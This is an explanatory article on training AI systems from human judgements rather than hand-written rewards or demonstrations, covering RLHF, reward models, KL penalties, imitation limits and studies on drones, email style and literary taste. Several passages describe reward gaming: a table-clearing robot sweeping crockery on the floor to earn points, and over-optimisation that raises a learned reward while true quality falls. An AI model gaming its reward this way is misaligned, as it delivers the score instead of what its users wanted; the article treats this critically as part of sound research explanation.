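# Learning from human judgements when nobody can demonstrate the task or the goal is subjective

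## Scores, demonstrations and judgements as ways to train a machine

In learning from human judgements, people compare or rate what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they favoured. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recounts how RLHF reached a wide public in 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI trained this way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued that judgements are the right source of a goal when no expert can perform the task, or when the goal is a matter of taste that nobody can write down. The alternatives are demonstrations of the task and rewards that need no human judge.

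A robot clearing a table after dinner has to choose at every moment how to move its arm, based on camera images and readings from its joints. The policy makes this choice. It is a function that takes in what the robot observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers until its choices are good. This requires some way to specify which choices are good. The robot's owner could write a reward function, a rule that gives each result a number. She could give a demonstration by clearing the table herself while the robot records what she does. Or she could give a judgement by watching two of the robot's own attempts and picking the better one.

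To write a reward function for a robot that clears tables, a person must define a cleared table in terms the robot's sensors can measure. To demonstrate the task, they must be able to perform it in a way the robot can copy, for instance by steering its arm. To judge the robot's work, they only need to recognise a well-cleared table. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing a good result and recognising one the generation-verification gap. Much of the case for training on judgements depends on the size of this gap.

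### A reward function written by hand

Given a reward function, reinforcement learning can train the policy by trial and error. The robot acts, a program computes the reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an attempt.

Some tasks have a built-in score that can serve as the reward. Video games keep a score and board games have a winner, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. For computer code, a test suite can supply a verifiable reward, which a program computes without a person judging each result. Clearing a table has no built-in score, so someone has to devise one. If the owner awards one point for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the tabletop, the robot can collect all the points by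 sweeping the crockery on to the floor. If she then subtracts ten points for each breakage, the robot's best policy is to leave behind every glass that it has more than a one-in-ten chance of dropping. She can keep revising the reward, but the problem is a general one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who use table-cleaning as an example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain that a simple reward function that roughly captures the intended behaviour will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without being what anyone wanted.

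### Demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what the demonstrator did. In its plainest version, behaviour cloning, the recording is a list of situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took, and training makes those actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the quantity to minimise as

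$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action, $h$ is what the robot had observed, $g$ is the task and $\pi$ is the policy. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds 0.11. Developers of language models use the same objective under the name supervised fine-tuning: people write good answers to a set of prompts, and each successive piece of text in an answer is an action to copy.

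Cloning can work well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor drone that learned to fly down a forest trail using footage from cameras worn by a hiker, labelled with the directions the hiker walked. The known weakness is that the recording covers only the situations the demonstrator encountered. If the gripper closes slightly off the rim of a plate, the plate tilts, and the robot faces a scene that no demonstration contains. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound. A standard remedy is to let the learner act, have the demonstrator supply the right action for each situation the learner reached, and retrain on all the data. This helps, but it creates more work for the demonstrator, who still has to know the right action.

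Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the reward function that the demonstrator seems to pursue. Most algorithms, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, begin with a random policy, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, and estimate a reward function that scores the demonstrations higher. They then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward function, compare again, and repeat until the policy behaves much like the demonstrator. This takes a lot of computation, because every round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. However, the robot practises in its surroundings during training, so its own small errors no longer lead it into unfamiliar situations.

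*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inferring a reward function from demonstrations an ill-posed problem, since several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. An owner who always carries the glasses out before the plates may be worried about the glasses, or they may just be nearer to her. Even a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any demonstration. Under the standard mathematical assumptions, demonstrations from a single environment never fully determine the reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that demonstrations in as few as two environments can, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two, but someone still has to perform the task in both.

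### Judgements

Training machines on human judgements is older than RLHF. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had a trainer watch a system and signal approval or disapproval. Their method, TAMER, fitted a model of those signals and chose the actions with the highest predicted approval. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) replaced the signals with an expert's rankings of a robot's behaviours. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) needed only a couple of dozen rankings on their two test problems because their algorithm chose which behaviour to show next. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari video games.

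When their procedure is applied to the table, the robot first makes many attempts with its current policy, which is random at the start. A program cuts short clips from these attempts, one or two seconds long in the original work, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or says they cannot be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these answers to predict which clip a person will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the reward that this model predicts. The new policy makes new attempts, the program draws new pairs from them, and the cycle repeats. In practice, all these steps run at the same time.

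The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch and score all of it. The reward model, a network trained on a modest number of comparisons, can score every moment of every attempt, including those no person sees.

To get from comparisons to a score, the method borrows a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Let $R(A)$ be the total reward that the model predicts over clip $A$, added up moment by moment, and $R(B)$ the same for clip $B$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

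$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the robot stacks two plates in clip $A$, for a predicted total reward of 2, and pushes a fork about in clip $B$, for a total of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip $A$ is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same figure, because only the difference counts. No difference gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' Elo numbers giving the chance that one beats the other. The rewards therefore have no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to an average of zero before using them.

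Fitting the reward model means choosing its internal numbers so that these predictions agree with what people chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\,\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

with the sum running over all the recorded pairs. If the person chose $A$, then $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0; for a tie both are one half. In the example, a person who prefers the plates adds 0.31 to the loss, and a person who prefers the fork adds 1.31. Training lowers the total by raising the predicted reward of preferred clips and lowering that of rejected ones, and it makes the largest corrections where the prediction was furthest off. Nobody tells the network that intact plates matter. It has to pick up on them because they help to account for the choices.

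People also make mistakes. Under the formula alone, if two options differ by 10 in total reward, the lower-reward option has almost no chance of being chosen, so one careless click on it would add 10 to the loss and distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. This changes the 73% in the example to 71%, caps every prediction at 95%, and limits the loss from a single mistake to about 3.

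Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips rather than give each clip a mark out of ten because they found that people compare far more consistently than they score, especially when the goal is qualitative. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also found that judges had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number.

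The reinforcement learning step is the usual one, except that the reward model replaces the hand-written reward function. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. The owner's judgements convey what to achieve, and the arm has to find out how by trial and error. She doesn't need to solve the credit assignment problem, which here means working out which of the arm's earlier movements led to the tidy table, whereas a demonstrator must already have solved it to act well.

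Fresh pairs cover behaviour that was missing from the early clips. Those clips show an arm flailing near some plates, so a reward model can learn from them that touching a plate is better than hitting the lamp, but not how to carry a full glass. Without fresh pairs, once the policy has improved enough to lift glasses, the reward model's scores for doing so are guesses, and reinforcement learning will favour whatever is scored too high. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on early comparisons captured part of the true goal, and that maximising this part could produce bizarre behaviour. How much fresh pairs matter seems to depend on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise online posts, judges preferred the version trained on comparisons collected throughout, rather than all at the start, 71% of the time. For the simpler job of continuing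 a story in a given style, collecting everything at the start worked about as well.

### The same loop for language models

With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward model usually gives one score to the finished text. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four answers at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt. They therefore used the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

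The larger change is that training now starts from a model that can already write, whereas the robot started from a random policy. The language model has learned from an enormous body of human text and, in present practice, has usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well. Lambert describes RLHF as the second of three kinds of training that follow pretraining on text. Supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the format of a helpful answer, RLHF works on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance where a program can check the result. A modern chatbot has therefore typically learned from demonstrations, judgements and scores.

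Developers want to keep what the model already knows, and the usual tool is a penalty on moving away from the starting point. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, the policy trains on the adjusted reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\rho$ the model it started from. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty. Most RLHF systems still used one in 2026, according to Lambert.

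The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, since people judged only the style, and staying close to the starting model kept the text coherent and on topic. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy reach a higher reward, but Ziegler and colleagues found that the text became less natural as the policy moved away from the starting model. Over-optimisation occurs when training against an imperfect reward continues to raise the reward while true quality falls. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is always an approximation. A stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation but slows training.

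Some of the imperfection comes from the judgements themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating comparisons as ground truth, because people make them under particular instructions and often under time pressure, two reasonable judges may differ, and a judge may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often people agreed when choosing the best of four texts, where chance agreement would be 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired judges 46% of the time on summaries of posts and 38% of the time on which text was the most positive in tone.

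## The case for judgements when nobody can perform the task

Judgements this inconsistent may look like a poor source for a machine's goal. The argument for relying on them starts from tasks where hand-written rewards and demonstrations both fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

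1. Nobody can write a reward function that captures the task.
2. Nobody can demonstrate the task.
3. People can still recognise success when they see it.
4. Therefore the machine has to learn the goal from people's judgements.

Put this way, the argument shows that judgements are necessary only if its first two premises are literally true. If someone could write the reward function given a week, or demonstrate the task after some practice, it shows at most that judgements are preferable, because they take less effort or give better results. Christiano and colleagues mostly use these weaker terms, saying that it is unclear how to construct a reward function for scrambling an egg, and that imitation does not directly apply to behaviour that people find difficult to demonstrate. Leike and colleagues go further on the first premise, suggesting that some intentions may have no simple, crisp formal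 definition, in which case a machine may have to learn them from data.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty. The easiest are tasks that people can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a gripper. Next are tasks that people cannot perform but can judge once they see the result, and the four-step argument is about these. The hardest are tasks that people cannot judge without help. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed that systems already trained on judgements should assist the judge.

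The case also depends on the unstated premise that trial and error will produce something worth choosing, since a judge can only choose between things the machine has done.

### What "nobody can perform it" can mean

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate because the robot's body is so different from a person's. Hopper, a simulated robot that researchers often use as a test, is a single jointed leg, so a person cannot show it how to do a backflip by doing one. They could try to work its joints by remote control, but the simulated robots in Christiano and colleagues' experiments set the force at every joint 10 to 40 times a second. People can still judge Hopper's attempts, because they can tell a backflip from a fall.

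In other cases the equipment suits a human operator, but the person lacks the skill. Someone who has just bought a drone can hold the controller but cannot fly a loop. Other people can, so premise 2 is false, and anyone who can hire a pilot can get demonstrations. Using judgements here widens the choice of teachers. Christiano and colleagues listed teaching by non-expert users among their aims.

In the most ambitious reading, a task nobody can perform is one that requires better work than any human can produce. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move now known as Move 37. Leike and colleagues say that no human would have recommended the move and that it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. People can play Go, but no record of human play would have taught a machine to prefer that move in that position.

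Go is an awkward example for the argument because its rules determine the winner and so supply a reward. It also shows that premise 3 needs care, because people can recognise an outcome without being able to recognise the quality of the actions that led to it. Even a novice can count the score at the end of a game, but Irving and colleagues point out that a person cannot tell whether a single move by a program of this strength is good unless they play about as well as the program does. The argument applies to a task above human ability only if the task has no written score and ends in a result that people can read.

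### Judging outcomes instead of actions

Leike and colleagues assume, as their third premise, that for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They allow "easier" to mean that judging takes less labour or effort, that it requires fewer insights, or that it is easier in the sense computer scientists use when they classify problems by difficulty.

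Irving and colleagues spell out the comparison with computer science. Let $q$ be a question, and let $H$ stand for the human, treated as a fast procedure that returns yes or no. If the human answers questions directly, a machine trained on the answers can at best learn to compute

$$H(q)$$

This corresponds to the class of problems called P, which a computer can solve quickly. If the human instead checks a proposed answer $x$, the machine can search for one that passes:

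$$\exists x.\; H(q, x)$$

The formula is "there is an $x$ that the human accepts", and it corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. For example, finding a school timetable in which no teacher or room has two classes at once may take a very long search, while checking a finished timetable for clashes takes minutes. Training on judgements would let a machine search for answers that a person then checks. Irving and colleagues present the comparison with NP only as an analogy, in which the human checks without error and the machine has unlimited computing power.

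Leike and colleagues also note that judging an answer is no easier than producing it when there are very few possible answers. Suppose a machine inspects the design of a bridge and reports only whether the bridge is safe. To judge a "yes", a person has to work out whether the bridge is safe, which is the whole task. They think judging becomes easier again if the machine must also explain its answer, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. The assumption that judging is easier is about what people can do, so only experiments with people can establish how often it holds.

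Judging is expected to demand less of people than demonstrating, in large part because the machine handles credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the result. A person who demonstrates Go must know which moves tend to win, while someone who judges a finished game only has to know who won. This advantage is lost if people have to judge single actions. Some training methods ask a person to say how promising the current situation is, or how much better an action was than the machine's usual choice. According to Leike and colleagues, these methods, like demonstrations, require the person to know roughly what the best behaviour would be, and typically do not lead to performance far above human level. A person with some insight into which moves matter can still pass it on by rewarding progress in that direction.

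In the experiments, the machine takes on only part of this burden. A clip one or two seconds long rarely includes the outcome. If a robot leans backwards in one, the judge has to decide whether it is starting a flip or a fall, which is credit assignment on a small scale. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that people also weigh the moments within a clip unequally and react strongly to a few striking ones, such as a robot tipping over. The usual reward model adds up every moment with equal weight. Theirs learned how much weight to give each moment and took into account what had happened earlier in the clip. On four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze, policies trained with the usual reward model averaged 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Policies trained with their model averaged 49, and those trained with the tasks' own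 reward function averaged 59.

### Whether imitation has a ceiling

If no one can perform a task well enough, there are no adequate demonstrations to copy. Irving and colleagues write that, with enough data, a machine trained on human answers can reproduce any pattern in them, but can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, applies the point to writing. Many of the researchers had at first preferred demonstrations, because a complete written answer carries more information than a choice between two. They found that the answers varied a great deal from writer to writer, and that a model trained on them learned this variation, including the poor work, and could do no better than the most skilled writer. With comparisons, the reward model quickly learned to give low scores to bad answers, and the worst of them disappeared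 over successive rounds of training. People could also choose sensibly between two answers that were better than anything they could have written, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting. The report hypothesises that RLHF is responsible for the superior writing of language models in general.

The exception for unsystematic errors can be large, because a policy that learns entirely from people can still outperform each of them. Suppose 80% of people answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly and the rest err at random, so that different people fail on different questions. A policy that reproduces the mix of human answers is right 80% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer is right almost every time. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that AI matched human performance on many tests largely by learning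 to predict what humans would do, but denies that it has to stop there. Human performance is harder to exceed when people share the same error, because the most common answer is then wrong, and when nobody takes the best action.

In a 2025 essay quoted in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, write that imitating humans is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence by itself. However, they propose learning from the consequences of acting in the world, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes. A limit on imitation therefore supports using rewards that need no human judge at least as much as it supports using human judgements.

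Inverse reinforcement learning does not necessarily escape the ceiling either. Paul Christiano's essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, available on Arbital, examines an influential algorithm of this kind that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Christiano observes that a machine trained this way never outperforms the expert and also picks up the expert's measurable quirks. But he doubts that imitation has to stop at human level, because demonstrators can use AI systems to demonstrate things they could not do alone. He thinks the bigger problem is that copying a person can be harder than accomplishing the person's goal.

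### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also by Christiano, illustrates this with a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

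There are then three possible results: a fast success, a slow success and a collapse. The robot never produces the first and the person never produces the second. Let $f$ be the probability that the robot fails, so that it stacks slowly with probability $1-f$. On a given attempt, the robot and the person do the same thing only if both fail, and the chance of this is

$$0.05 \times f$$

The match rate is highest when $f = 1$, so the robot that matches the person most often is the one that always fails, and it matches them 5% of the time.

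The KL divergence, which RLHF uses to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, leads to the same choice. For each result the robot produces, take the logarithm of the robot's probability divided by the person's, then average over the robot's results. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the calculation divides by zero, because the person never does so, and the divergence is infinite. A robot that always fails has a divergence of

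$$\ln \frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$$

and this is the only finite value available.

| The robot's policy | Chance of matching the person | Divergence from the person | Chance of a finished stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Fails half the time | 2.5% | infinite | 50% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

Behaviour cloning does not help, even though it averages over the person's results instead of the robot's. The robot cannot reproduce the fast successes shown in 95% of the demonstrations. It can reduce the loss only on the 5% that show a collapse, and it does so by collapsing more often.

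A judge who compares the robot's own attempts prefers the slow successes to the collapses, so training on these judgements moves the robot towards stacking slowly every time. This happens even if the judge also likes speed, because none of the attempts is fast.

The difficulty is that the robot cannot move as fast as the person. If it could, it could copy the person and succeed 95% of the time. The example is a stronger argument against copying behaviour than against demonstrations in general. An algorithm that watched the person and inferred that the goal was a finished stack would train the robot to build one slowly. Christiano lists inverse reinforcement learning as one sensible solution and maximising a rater's score as another. However, the algorithm may infer the wrong goal. In the Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning, a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which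 the machine cannot learn to do. The algorithm may infer that collecting stars is what distinguishes the human and reward only that. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

Christiano had been interested in copying because it seemed safe. A machine that only does what its user would do will not carry out a catastrophic plan unless the user would. The blocks example undermines that assurance, because the robot people want does something the person never does, and a robot that imitates imperfectly may do many different things, depending on how it approximates the person.

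### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested training on judgements in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used afterwards to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also let attempts continue after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have revealed part of the goal.

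Contractors who were unfamiliar with the algorithm made most of the comparisons, one every three to five seconds. They were asked to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and were given a short guide for each task. For the two-legged Walker, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.

After 700 comparisons per robotics task, the policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the hidden reward functions, though less consistently. The researchers also replaced the human judge with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful as one of the program's and equally useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the humans did better than the program. They had been told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful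 hint. The results with human judges come from one run per task, so luck may account for some of the differences.

Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of a person's time. The policies improved substantially on most games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some. In the driving game Enduro, the same algorithm did better when trained on human judgements than on the game's score. A random driver hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gives the algorithm little to learn from, whereas the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human judgements never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. DeepMind's account of the study, *Learning through human feedback*,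 lists Breakout as a second game in which the method failed.

Premise 3 can be true of a task and still not be enough, as Qbert shows. Anyone can see that a player has cleared a level, but it is harder to tell which of two clips, each under two seconds long, shows more progress towards clearing it. The researchers had found that people struggle to tell what an Atari game is about from short clips, so they asked the contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it, which gave them a little experience of performing the task.

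These experiments don't test the argument on the tasks it is meant for, because the tasks all had reward functions and people can play Atari games (a later study trained on demonstrations and judgements together). Three further experiments come closer. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. None of these behaviours had a score, so the evidence that the training succeeded is the videos. The researchers made the judgements themselves, so the experiments show that people who understood the robots and the algorithm could teach new behaviour by judging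 it. They don't show whether the non-expert users in the original list of aims could do the same.

Even the backflip does not satisfy premise 1. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the study, calls the backflip simple to judge but challenging to specify. According to a footnote, however, the researchers wrote a working reward function for it in two hours. The function multiplies the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor that depends mostly on its height. OpenAI considered the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from judgements. The comparison supports the weaker conclusion that judgements were preferable here, because they took half the time and produced a flip the researchers liked better.

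Kim and colleagues later made the task harder, using 300 comparisons to teach Hopper to turn over twice in each jump. The reward function has to count the rotations, so the usual reward model, which scores each moment without reference to earlier ones, could not teach this jump. The researchers again judged the comparisons themselves, arguing that robot control requires judgements from experts in the field. If they are right, most people may be unable to judge such tasks, even if judging takes less skill than performing.

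### Acrobatic flight

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, took the method from simulation to a physical drone, which learned the powerloop, a vertical loop flown repeatedly. One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long, and gave usable answers for 1,000 of them. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The researchers then loaded the policy onto a real 220-gram drone, which flew the loops without further training. With the same settings, they also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human judgements alone, without writing a reward function.

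Merk and colleagues did write a reward function for the powerloop. It rewarded speed around a target circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands, and a policy trained on it also flew the loop on the real drone. But the function agreed with the human judge on only 60.7% of the pairs in which the judge had a preference, where guessing would give 50%. The judge had designed the function, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the mismatch. Merk and colleagues conclude that observers respond to smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to put into a formula. With only one judge, however, we cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from what the formula left out and how much from the judge's own inconsistency.

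Human pilots fly loops too, so the drone is another case in which some people have the skill but the teacher doesn't need it. The policy also had to produce a loop before anyone could reward it, and many of the simulated drones never got beyond half a flip. To compare algorithms, the researchers used a program that judged clips by the hand-written reward function. A standard version of training on comparisons reached 55.2% of the reward achieved by training directly on that function, and the researchers' own version reached 88.4%. Their version used five reward models and gave the policy a bonus for trying things on which the models' predictions differed, since this was where the least had been learned. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs varied widely.

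A person watching the clips could see the drone's path but not how fast it was rotating about each axis or how much energy it was using, and their judgement could depend on the camera angle. If a loop looked smooth from the chosen angle, they might not penalise the policy for wasting power or straying to one side.

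## The case for judgements when the goal is subjective

A drone's owner might approve a loop that looks smooth but wastes power. Whether that loop is a failure depends on what she wanted. If she wanted efficient flying, her approval was a mistake, and an engineer could show this with a power meter. If she wanted a loop that looks good from where she stands, nobody can overrule her. People call both goals subjective because neither comes with a formula, but only her judgement of efficiency can be shown to be wrong.

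Taste in stories is like the loop that only has to look good. When a reader asks for a story she will enjoy, success means that she enjoys it. Nobody can write a formula for a good medical explanation either, but a patient can be wrong about which explanation is better, as when she prefers a clear, confident account of the wrong illness. Her judgement is only evidence of quality, and possibly poor evidence, since she may also prefer an explanation that flatters her. A physician's judgement would be better evidence, and a blood test might be better still.

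The argument for judgements is strongest when the goal is a matter of taste. Its third premise, that people can recognise success when they see it, is then close to true by definition, and any other source of reward must eventually be checked against the person's verdict. When the goal is objective but hard to define, the premise depends on the judges' skill and may be false. Many goals combine both kinds. A patient is the authority on whether an explanation was clear to her, but not on whether it was correct. Even in matters of taste, a single click is only evidence of what a person likes, because she may be tired or may change her mind on a second reading.

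Leike and colleagues' first assumption is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, even where nobody can formalise them. They reason that most people learn what others want, and that machine-learning systems have already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs in pictures, given enough labelled examples. The comparison fits hard-to-define goals better than taste, because thousands of people can label a photograph and a label can be wrong, whereas only one person can label her own taste. The assumption also doesn't favour judgements over demonstrations, because examples of what a person wants might teach a machine just as well as judgements of its output.

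### Showing taste instead of judging it

The main objection to the argument from taste is that a goal nobody can put into words may still be easy to demonstrate. For example, someone who likes short, dry emails can usually write one.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, built a method called DITTO on this idea. A user supplies fewer than ten pieces of writing, and DITTO turns them into comparisons. After brief fine-tuning on the user's pieces, the model makes its own attempts at the same prompts, and the method assumes that the user would prefer her own piece to any of them. It also assumes that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. If $D_E$ stands for the user's pieces and $D_t$ for the model's attempts at round $t$, the assumed ranking is

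$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

Each round draws pairs from this ranking and trains the policy on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model. A handful of demonstrations can therefore yield unlimited comparisons without the user having to make any of them.

In a study with 16 people, many of them doctoral students, each participant wrote or edited four emails for training. They then compared emails that different methods wrote for new tasks, without knowing which method wrote which. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons, and those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% when its prompt included the participant's examples, 46.9% when the participant wrote and refined the instructions, and 27.3% with neither. Participants got slightly worse results by describing what they wanted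 than by showing it, which supports the premise that taste is hard to write down but not the conclusion that machines must learn it from judgements.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations and judgements directly, though with only one person, a member of the research team, who supplied four demonstrations and separately judged 500 pairs of the model's outputs. Training on the 500 judgements did not teach the model the person's style. None of the original model's emails were much like this person's, so choosing between them could not convey the style. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations and drew the pairs from that version, judgements helped, but it still took more than 500 of them to match DITTO. A bigger study might find a different ratio of judgements to demonstrations, but choosing between the model's outputs would still not convey a style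 far from what the model usually writes.

The demonstrations in this study worked partly because the participants could write the emails they wanted. But the study still used judgements to measure success, so DITTO would have failed if the participants had disliked its emails, even if those emails closely matched the examples.

### Literary style and two groups of readers

A reader who cannot write like her favourite novelist can still use the novelist's books as demonstrations. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured how much a model can learn from such books. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, who wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. For each passage, the writer received twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description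 of the style and an outline of the content. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material as a prompt.

For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on that author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts, had a model describe what happens in each, and trained GPT-4o to produce the excerpt from the description. This is imitation learning, although GPT-4o had already had general training on human judgements.

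The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Judges chose the passage closer to the author's style, or the better written one. The table shows the share of verdicts that favoured the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
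|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The experts reversed their verdict after the model was fine-tuned. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers as a whole preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to that of the trained writers, and how much the author had written made little difference. Demonstrations had taught the model something that the best prompts of the time had not. However, the passages were short and their content was fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test plot or structure. The method also needs an author whose books match the reader's taste. Someone who wants a kind of story that nobody has written has no books to supply, though she could recognise the story if a machine produced it. Even a reader who chooses books for a machine to copy is already judging other people's finished work.

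Experts and lay readers valued different things in the writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same design with 131 lay judges and analysed the reasons people gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. In the larger study, experts marked down prompted passages that software could identify as AI-written, partly because of their clichés, but general readers did not.

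If the goal is a story that the reader enjoys, the general readers made no mistake, and the experts have different taste. But the general readers' verdicts are weak evidence if the goal is good writing in a sense that takes training to perceive. Both descriptions are consistent with what the readers chose and differ only in what they take the goal to be, so the experiment cannot decide between them.

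The experts didn't regard their own verdicts as final either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Some questioned their criteria for good writing, and some came to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. A developer who trains a model on people's taste therefore has to decide whether to use the verdicts they give blind or the ones they give when they know where the text came from.

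### A reward built from expert texts

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) side with the experts in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They argue that reward models trained on non-experts' rankings inherit the non-experts' limits, and so cannot certify the quality that matters most. They found that language models, which many developers now use in place of human judges, also undervalue expert writing.

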